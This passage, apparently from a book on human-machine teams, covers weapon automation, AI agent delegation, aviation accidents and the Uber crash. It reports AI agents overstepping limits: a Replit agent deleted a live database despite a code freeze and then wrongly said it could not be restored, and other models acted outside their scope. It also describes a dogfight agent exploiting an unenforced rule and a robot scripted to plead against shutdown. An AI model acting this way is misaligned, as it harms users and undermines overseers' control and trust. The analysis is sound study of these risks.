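Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until a human authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it. The modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Hawley says the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to manage each step.

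In the Tornado case, the UK inquiry found that the crew launched the missile. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry therefore criticized the rules, which let the crew fire in self-defense without enough protection for friendly aircraft. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been an incoming missile.

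After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing, but left the batteries in automatic mode. Hawley writes that on April 2, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. With the launchers ready, the system fired automatically. In Central Command's account, however, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles.

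If Hawley is right, standby was a poor safeguard because ending it both made a launch possible and started one. A separate command to fire would have let the director prepare the launchers while still deciding whether to fire. Hawley reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not aborting the engagement. Hawley disagreed because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

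The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. This reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval. Hawley says the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

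### What the crews had learned

The UK inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but in the wrong skills. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had practiced recognizing generic threats more than false alarms. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded.

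Hawley says that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but the results didn't reach training or operating procedures. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and units often put inexperienced people in important crew positions. Hawley had also written a paper in 1992 warning about automation in air defense. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

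In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is effectively a fully automated weapon. He also doubts that training can completely overcome the difficulty of monitoring automation for long periods. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it didn't substantially lengthen the training.

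The two shootdowns only partly support the Defense Science Board's recommendation for more operator oversight and control. More time and a better picture of the airspace might have saved the Tornado. But in Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, several people checked the identification and all got it wrong, so having another person approve the launch from the same data probably wouldn't have helped. The board also accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation, which limits how much control a crew can take back.

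### Friendly fire without a clear automation fault

People make similar mistakes with little machine involvement. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in what Central Command called an apparent case of friendly fire (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aircrew ejected safely.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during combat with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles. Central Command declined to confirm this. In December, Central Command was investigating whether friendly fire had brought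 down a US F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). None of these reports shows that automation was at fault.

### Drone wingmen and AI dogfights

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft fly near crewed jets and can carry missiles, so they could collide with their partners or fire on them by mistake. The first two types, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025.

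The drones' authority differs by function. In the test with an F-22 pilot, the YFQ-44A's software chose the maneuvers, but the Air Force says humans keep oversight of weapon release. "Oversight" could mean that a person must approve each shot, or only that a person can stop it. Patriot crews in automatic mode could only stop the system from firing, so the difference matters to anyone flying in front of the drone.

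Earlier tests with AI pilots show why the flying itself needs rules. In 2020, an AI agent from Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agent relied on head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force forbids in training because the aircraft might collide. The simulation rewarded the agent for winning and didn't enforce that restriction.

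In 2022 and 2023, DARPA and the Air Force moved to real aircraft with the X-62A, a modified F-16. Human pilots in mock combat normally keep at least 500 feet apart and stay above a minimum altitude, and the AI agents also had to follow such training rules. The testers began with defensive maneuvers before trying offensive and nose-to-nose ones. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

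The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have closed that distance in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake. The software therefore had to enforce the separation rule itself, as it does in a factory robot. An uncrewed wingman has no safety pilot on board, so it depends even more on such limits and on separate monitors like those in Auto GCAS.

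### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use.

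The word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Hawley describes a similar problem with an older requirement for "positive human control" of missile defenses. Nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having a person at the control station. A collaborative combat aircraft could satisfy the directive with a human approving each target, or perhaps with much less human involvement if the mission left no time for approval.

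*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. It accepts that autonomy is useful when decisions must be fast or communications fail, but argues that AI models are also most fragile, and operators most likely to defer to them, in these conditions. The Tornado case fits this argument fairly well, since the crew that fired had a poor link to headquarters and about a minute to decide, and had been trained to trust the machine.

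A legal minimum would be hard to write for missile defense. Requiring a person to approve every interception could leave troops undefended, as the Air Force's restriction on Patriot might have done. Directive 3000.09 avoids this problem by exempting some human-supervised weapons from its senior review when they defend bases or vehicles against fast or massed attacks. But Patriot was defending against fast attacks when it shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, so such an exemption would also need strict rules for identifying friendly aircraft.

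## Software agents acting on delegated authority

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out with other software. What it can do depends on the accounts its user connects to it, whereas a Patriot battery can do great damage but only by launching missiles. With an email login, a company card and a shared drive, an agent can write to strangers, spend money and delete files during a single task.

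*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which an AI agent is less predictable as a teammate than earlier machines. It chooses and revises its steps as it works, so nobody knows all of them when the task begins. Its reports and explanations read well even when the evidence behind them is weak. Its behavior can also change from one task to the next because the developer updates the model, someone adds a tool, or the agent stores new facts about its user.

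Auto GCAS has only one recovery maneuver, so testers could test it many times before the system entered service. Nobody can test a software agent that thoroughly, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

### Technical access and authorized scope

An agent's technical access is everything its logins and tools let it do. It is usually much larger than the agent's authorized scope, which is the set of actions, resources and purposes the delegating person has permitted.

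Suppose an office manager connects an agent to her own accounts and asks it to go through a shared finance folder, list the customers who haven't paid, and draft reminders for her to check.

| Action | Does the agent have access? | Is it within scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Draft the reminders | Yes | Yes |
| Send the reminders | Yes | No |
| Open the payroll file in the same folder | Yes | No |
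| Delete invoices that look like duplicates | Yes | No |
| Refund a customer who seems to have paid twice | Yes | No |

The office software treats all six actions alike because each one comes from the manager's account. The agent could do the last four without breaking into anything or having bad intentions. Sending the reminders is an obvious next step, and the refund might be correct.

She also never mentioned payroll or refunds. A human assistant would probably work out that they were off limits, but an agent has to infer this from the omission.

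One remedy is to narrow the access to fit the scope more closely. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives the example of a digital token that lets an agent into one project folder and only allows it to read. Such a token would stop the agent from deleting invoices, sending email or issuing refunds. But the agent could still open the payroll file, and the token can't restrict why the agent reads a file. Reading a file is the permitted first step both in finding out who owes money and in copying customers' addresses into a marketing list.

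Common software doesn't always make it easy to set even basic limits on an agent's access. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to data and tools, gives an agent either full use of a tool or none. It has no built-in way to give the agent read-only access.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to make no changes without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

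The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. He lost time and confidence, and he might have lost the records too if he had believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, and said it would add a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not change anything.

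Lemkin's freeze narrowed the agent's scope but left its access unchanged, so his database was safe only as long as the agent obeyed. Replit's changes reduce that access, which is a better safeguard against this kind of accident because it works even when the agent misunderstands or ignores the instruction.

### Delegating a task step by step

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a general framework for delegation to AI agents, including delegation by one agent to another. It covers the process from assigning a task to determining who is accountable for the result.

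Before assigning a task, the delegator considers how much damage a failure would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily someone could check the work. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending one or deleting a database isn't. If nobody can check the result, the delegator splits the task into smaller pieces until someone can check each one. For example, "Deal with the late payers" might become a list of names with invoice numbers, which the office manager can verify in minutes, and a set of draft emails.

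The delegator also decides the agent's role, its resources, how often it reports, and whether it must follow a narrow specification or may set its own subgoals. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents bid for tasks in open markets and sign automated contracts with built-in penalties for breaches. That is far more than is needed to list unpaid invoices, and they accept that simple, low-risk tasks should skip most of it.

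An agent can have standing permission for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it should get access only when a task requires it and lose that access when the task ends, with a human's approval where appropriate. One reason for these limits is the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing valid credentials. For example, an email that appears to come from a supplier might persuade the agent to change the supplier's bank details, and the change would reach the payment system under a manager's genuine login.

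Permissions should also end automatically if monitoring software flags suspicious behavior or the agent's reputation suddenly drops. This limits how long a failure can continue, but an agent can delete a database before its reputation drops.

The framework gives agents with better reputations more freedom, which creates another weakness. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A thousand accurate lists of invoices would be little evidence that the agent should be allowed to issue refunds.

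**Monitoring.** The delegator can either check only the final result or follow the work as it happens. Following the work takes more effort, but Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential for long or critical tasks. The delegator can ask the agent for updates or inspect the files and databases it is changing. Lemkin's experience suggests that direct inspection is better, at least as a check on what the agent reports. The agent's written reasoning is less reliable than it seems, because it doesn't always match what the model is doing.

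Supervisors also get tired of checking, and if an agent asks for approval too often, they start approving out of habit. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to let low-risk steps through and require a reason or a manual step when the stakes or uncertainty are higher.

Suppose the agent delegates translation of the reminders to a second agent. The first agent should pass on only the permissions that translation requires, so the translator can read the drafts and nothing else in the folder. This limits the damage if someone hijacks the translator.

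The manager can't easily supervise the translator herself, so under the framework, her own agent checks the translator's work and sends her a signed report. This helps only if her agent is a competent checker. Small misunderstandings can also build up along a chain of agents when each one carries out whatever isn't clearly forbidden. If each handover preserved the user's intention 95% of the time, five handovers would preserve it only about 77% of the time.

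**Accountability.** An agent is responsible for everything in the task it accepted, including the parts it gave to others. For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for whatever happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Accepting liability means little unless a company or a deposit backs the agent, since software has no money of its own. They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame. That person would have responsibility without control, the same fault that Flemisch and his colleagues found in cars.

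Nobody has tested the framework as a whole. Its most convincing parts, such as narrow and temporary permissions, come from ordinary computer security. It is less useful when the scope depends on things the user never said.

### Authority that grows during a task

A user can also lose track of what she has delegated even if the agent never disobeys a clear instruction. Lou and colleagues warn of "silent" authority expansion as an agent's work moves from one stage to the next.

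The agent's authority over the unpaid invoices could grow naturally, in small steps. In the first week, the agent drafts reminders and the manager sends them. Customers reply with questions, so she lets the agent answer the simple ones. One customer asks for two more weeks, and the agent agrees because that seems the quickest way to get the money. A month later, it is negotiating payment plans, and the company is giving credit on terms that nobody there approved.

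Lou and colleagues conclude that a person can't delegate a long task once and for all. They want the agent to obtain fresh authorization before it does any of three things:

1. extends its plan beyond the original task
2. commits resources irreversibly
3. gives part of the work to outside tools or systems

They also describe "oversight decoupling", in which a supervisor knows the state of the task but no longer controls how the agent makes decisions. The manager might read an accurate list of unpaid invoices every Friday and never learn that the agent has become more generous to customers who complain.

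It can be hard to tell when the agent has reached a checkpoint. If the agent has to judge whether its plan still fits the original task, the safeguard depends on the same judgment that let the task grow. Other software could enforce some checkpoints by watching for definite events, such as a first payment or a message to a new recipient, but it would miss the offer of two extra weeks because that is an email to an existing customer. A read-only token would have prevented that offer, but only until the manager allowed the agent to send replies.

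Lou and colleagues offer a theoretical argument without data, so their paper can't show how often authority expands in this way. Developers do take the wider problem of scope seriously. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

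Staying reliably within scope is a demanding standard for long tasks. If an agent has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding its scope at each step, it has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps. A company that ran a hundred such tasks a day could expect the agent to exceed its scope in about five of them.

### What people want to hand over

If scope depends partly on what users leave unsaid, it helps to know what they generally want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey used 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

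The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. Only 15% of the answers were "the entire amount", and 16% were "none". On a scale from 0 to 4, travel scored highest at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest at 1.51.

Communication also had the largest share of people who wanted complete automation, at 25%. This is in tension with the advice to be most careful about irreversible actions, because a message can't be unsent once somebody has read it. People may have been thinking about how tedious the task was rather than what could go wrong.

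Trust in the agent was strongly related to wanting more automation. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with wanting almost half a point more automation. Worry about privacy varied a lot between areas but was not separately related to how much automation people wanted. People trusted an AI agent less (3.02 out of 5) than a human worker (3.41) or a human-AI team (3.43).

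Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least a little automation how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% described the AI as helping or working alongside the person, 48% described it as doing the task itself, and 26% described both. One participant wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming".

Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the human keeps the final say. Their count only partly supports this, since just 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted, in which case an agent would be wrong to treat their silence as permission.

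The participants rated imagined agents, and they liked AI more than most people do, with 62% having a positive attitude toward it. Their answers are better evidence of which tasks they would delegate first than of how much authority the general public would give an agent.

People who run agents can mean different things by control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) analyzes 698 discussion threads from two Reddit communities that became active in January 2026. In one, where people set up agents on their own computers, human control mostly meant permissions and limits on what an agent could run. In the other, which discussed a social network for AI agents, it had more to do with trust and whether an agent was what it claimed to be. A single analyst assigned the themes, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

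### Advisors, coaches and delegates

People may not prefer what works best for them. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested this with 243 people in 81 groups of three. The players traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and no one knew the others' values. On each of a game's nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined.

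Every group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help available in each:

- **Advisor:** the AI recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- **Coach:** the player drafted a move and the AI commented on it.
- **Delegate:** the AI made the move, and the player couldn't veto it.

All three used the same underlying model, and players could always choose to move without it. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a share of the maximum possible and compared the results with those of groups from an earlier study, which had no AI and averaged 0.537.

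| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who preferred it for future games | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Players who used it for at least one proposal | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Change in group gains | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
| p-value after correction for three comparisons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The remaining 21.4% of players preferred having no AI. The abstract calls the gain with the Delegate significant, but it was significant only before the correction (p = 0.033), so it is not well established, unlike the preference for the Advisor.

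Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers that the Advisor recommended, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% changed their own offer after hearing from the Coach. The Delegate's offers went to the other players unchanged.

Some results don't fit this explanation well. In the Advisor games, accepted trades that began with AI help were worth almost as much (3.20) as in the Delegate games (3.29), despite the players' changes. The difference was larger for trades that players proposed without AI, which were worth 2.68 in the Advisor games and 3.11 in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's good offers may have improved everyone's bargaining, but they also suspect that skilled players chose to play those games by hand.

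Groups with the Delegate scored about 0.62 (0.537 + 0.084), while simulated all-AI groups scored 0.595. If human interference were the whole problem, groups that used the Delegate for only half of their proposals shouldn't have matched groups with no humans. The gap could be due to chance, but so could much of the effect that interference is supposed to explain. The AI also took more than 10 seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider advice from the Advisor or Coach.

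The experiment also provides little evidence about agents that exceed their scope, because none of its agents could. The Delegate had access only to chip trades, so its access matched its scope. This is a point in favor of delegating fully inside a tightly restricted environment, where the worst outcome is a bad trade.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI prepares a move and makes it after a short delay unless the user objects, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. As with the robot and the beam, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much would be lost by waiting and by making mistakes.

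### Harm to outsiders

Lemkin chose to use an agent, stood to gain from it, and could complain to the company that made it. An agent may also affect people who never agreed to deal with it. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that had violated its instructions by posting publicly. The user of such a model can delete the post but not copies of it, and anyone the post misleads or exposes had no part in giving the model its task.

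Most safeguards for delegation protect the user. A spending limit caps what she can lose. A request for confirmation lets her stop an action that would hurt her, but she may approve one that hurts somebody else. If an office manager's agent drafts harsh reminders to customers who have already paid, she might approve all of them because her own records wrongly show the bills as unpaid.

Accountability has the same gap. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, liability follows a chain of contracts: the user can hold her agent's provider to its agreement, and the provider can do the same with whoever did the work. A customer who receives a false demand for money has no contract with any of the agents. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that technical measures need support from institutions and regulation, at least against deliberate misuse, but an outsider harmed by an honest mistake also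 needs someone to complain to.

The chip game gave outsiders better protection because another player had to accept each trade, so the Delegate couldn't just take people's chips. Players who made no AI proposals in the Delegate games gained 0.218 on average, compared with 0.179 for players in the earlier study without AI. That difference wasn't significant after correction either, but it gives no sign that the Delegate exploited these players.

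Agents can also harm the people who work for them. Tomašev and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing and delivery companies, whose software assigns work to drivers and sets their targets. The research links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. These drivers are the software's partners in the work but have almost no say over what it can require them to do.

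## How people can harm the machine or defeat its help

People can damage the machines they work with or waste the help those machines offer. Wasting that help can do far more harm than breaking a robot, as it did in the 2002 midair collision over southern Germany.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were on converging courses at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that warns crews about nearby traffic and, if a collision looks likely, advises them to climb or descend. The two TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. TCAS doesn't move the controls, so each crew has to carry out the advice it receives.

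BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend 1,000 feet quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb, just as the pilot starts down | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew follows it |
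| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died in the collision. Three seconds after the Tupolev's first advisory, its copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying pulled back enough to stop the descent from steepening, but he pushed the nose down again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. Eight seconds before the collision, the copilot mentioned the climb advisory again. He was right both times, but he had no official duties on that flight.

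The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had just stayed level. The controller's plan would have produced a similar gap if the Boeing had stayed level.

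The controller couldn't see the TCAS advisories on his radar. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS advised it, and by then he had twice told the Tupolev's crew to descend. He also told them that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was on their left. He was working alone because managers at the Zurich control center had for years let the second controller rest on quiet nights.

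BFU lists the Tupolev's descent against the advisory as an immediate cause, along with the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. But it also blames incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS rules. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguous international rules had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret the required procedure differently. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* says that pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS under US rules if it disagreed with a controller.

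The danger was also known. Albright describes a near-collision in Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave one aircraft an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. Two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet. Law (2002) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, described another such conflict in *ACAS Bulletin 1* and urged all crews to follow the advisories, but the bulletin came out after the Überlingen collision.

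In October 2002, the German investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require this. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that the design of TCAS allows pilots only one response to an advisory, which is to follow it. A pilot who does the opposite also makes the other crew's advisory wrong.

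After the MCAS crashes, it would be reckless to tell pilots always to obey automation. The rule suits TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, because pilots have only seconds to act and the other aircraft's crew is relying on them to obey. The pilots also keep control of the aircraft and can refuse advice that would fly them into something else.

But TCAS had a weakness too. It kept advising the Boeing to descend while the Tupolev was descending toward the same height. A later version, 7.1, is better at detecting when both aircraft are descending and can reverse its advice. Europe made it compulsory for airliners by December 2015. The new rule makes crews less likely to disobey an advisory, but the software still has to cope with crews that disobey or never hear one.

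### The Uber test car

On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

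The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labeled her first as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

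The car's software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited its braking to 0.71 g, or 7 meters per second squared. If an emergency called for harder braking, the software held off braking for one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator stepped in. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent a crash after that second, the software slowed the car gradually, because Uber hadn't allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

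The car did not alert its operator when the one-second delay began. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Without the restrictions on braking, the car would probably still have hit the woman, but much more slowly. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was about 22 meters from her when the software recognized the emergency, and it was going 43 miles per hour. Police found that it could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 meters, plus the distance it traveled while the brakes reached full force. At 0.71 g it would have needed about 27 meters. Uber's design therefore let the software brake firmly in moderate emergencies but only gently in the worst ones.

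The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which of two conflicting commands to follow. That problem resembles the one at Überlingen, and Uber handled it by disabling one of the two systems. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test with a crash dummy gave similar results.

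The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she didn't look up for 26.5 seconds. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman crossing the road and start braking in time. It gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely watched the video from the camera facing the operator.

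Naming one probable cause makes the operator's role look more separate from Uber's than it was. Uber's emergency plan depended on prolonged monitoring, which people do badly. The operator chose to watch a show, but a company that gives someone this job should expect lapses and check for them.

### Whether the car and its operator were a team

*Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* (Lawless, 2020) calls the car a "poor team player" because it failed to alert the operator seconds earlier. *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (Lawless, 2022) attributes the crash to a lack of interdependence and argues that the car and its operator never became a team. In his view, the car should have recognized the operator's complacency and stopped safely.

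An earlier collision alarm would have made little difference by itself, because the software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact and the operator looked up about 0.2 seconds later. To alert her several seconds earlier, the software would have had to report that it couldn't identify something near the vehicle's path. It kept changing the object's label, which would have been a good reason for such an alert. But if the alert sounded for every object the software couldn't identify, operators might learn to ignore it, as pilots did with early ground-warning systems.

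Lawless is more convincing about the operator's attention. Uber already had a camera pointed at her, and after the crash it installed a system that alerts an operator and their supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Of the changes Uber made, this is the closest to what Lawless wanted. Uber also brought back the second operator, changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and let its own software brake hard to make a crash less severe.

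However, "a lack of interdependence" is a confusing description. In the usual sense of the word, the car and operator were highly interdependent. The car relied on her to handle emergencies, and she relied on it to drive while she watched her show. They lacked the communication and mutual monitoring that would have made this reliance safe. An engineer who tried to fix this by making them more dependent on each other could make it worse.

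Lawless incorrectly wrote in 2020 that engineers had disabled the brakes to make the car ride better. According to the NTSB, Uber delayed emergency braking because of false alarms, and Volvo's system was off because of radar and brake conflicts. Lawless also proposes that a well-matched team produces less entropy than its separate members, but he doesn't calculate this for the car and its operator, so the crash can't confirm that part of his theory.

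### Protecting a robot or giving it up

Damage to a machine can hurt the people who depend on it. Nobody was injured when an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar in 2003, but a damaged radar can't protect the troops around it. A team therefore has good reason to protect its robots even if it cares only about its human members. But it may have sent a robot so that no person would have to take the risk. Military planners call a drone "attritable" if it is cheap enough to lose.

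Suppose the rescue robot can hold up a failing wall while the medic escapes. This lowers her risk of death by 10 percentage points but destroys the robot. If the team has a spare, the team should accept the loss. But suppose it is the only robot and would probably have dug out two more survivors who will otherwise die. Sacrificing it then saves 0.1 lives on average and probably loses two. Salge and Polani's idea of protecting the empowerment of both human and robot partly reflects this tradeoff. Many rescuers would still put the medic first, because they can see her and aren't sure the others are there.

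Experiments suggest that people also respond to how humanlike a robot seems. In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), Nijssen, Müller and colleagues gave participants dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one individual to save a group of people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. Participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot when its description emphasized human qualities, particularly feelings, and some would have let people come to harm to spare it.

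These were imagined choices, and people under real pressure may act differently. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists, who sometimes named their robots and felt angry or sad when one was destroyed. The specialists said these feelings didn't affect their decisions, though people aren't always good judges of what influences them.

Sympathy can also make it harder to take a robot's authority away. In a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, participants worked with a small humanoid robot and could then switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. The researchers had scripted the plea, so it was not evidence that the robot wanted to stay on. A manufacturer could use the same trick to discourage people from shutting down a dangerous machine.

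### Self-protection and the transfer of control

A robot often has to protect itself because its operator is far away, busy or working with a delayed picture. Asimov's Third Law lets a robot protect its own existence as long as this doesn't conflict with protecting or obeying humans. In "Beyond Asimov" (2009), Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who described the responsibility-authority double bind, propose three replacements for Asimov's laws:

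1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole human-robot work system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as this protection provides a smooth transfer of control to other agents and is consistent with the first two laws.

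The first law puts the main duty on the people who deploy the robot. The third requires designers to make the robot able to protect itself, since a robot that drives off a ledge while waiting for a command is useless. It also limits how the robot may protect itself, because a robot that suddenly drops a task to save itself leaves the consequences to its partner, who may not know the task is now hers.

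Suppose the robot is holding a beam over the medic when a motor in its arm starts to overheat. Letting go would save the motor but injure her. Under the third law, the robot should warn her as the temperature rises, tell her how long it can hold on, and keep holding while she puts a prop under the beam. If there isn't time for that, the first law should take priority and the robot should keep holding until the motor fails.

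The Uber car's transfer of control fell far short of this standard, although its software was designed to avoid false alarms rather than to protect itself. After driving for 19 minutes, the system gave the operator 0.2 seconds to take over, which is too little time for a person to look up, understand the scene and brake. Her role as backup made her responsible, but she had no realistic chance to take control.

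Murphy and Woods's rule doesn't specify how much damage a robot should accept to make a handover smooth. Designers would have to decide that for each task, much as they have to decide how long a machine should wait for an answer.

### Letting an AI system end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic began letting two of its language models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations in its consumer chat service. Anthropic intended this feature for extreme cases in which users are persistently harmful or abusive, such as repeated requests for sexual content involving children or for help with mass violence.

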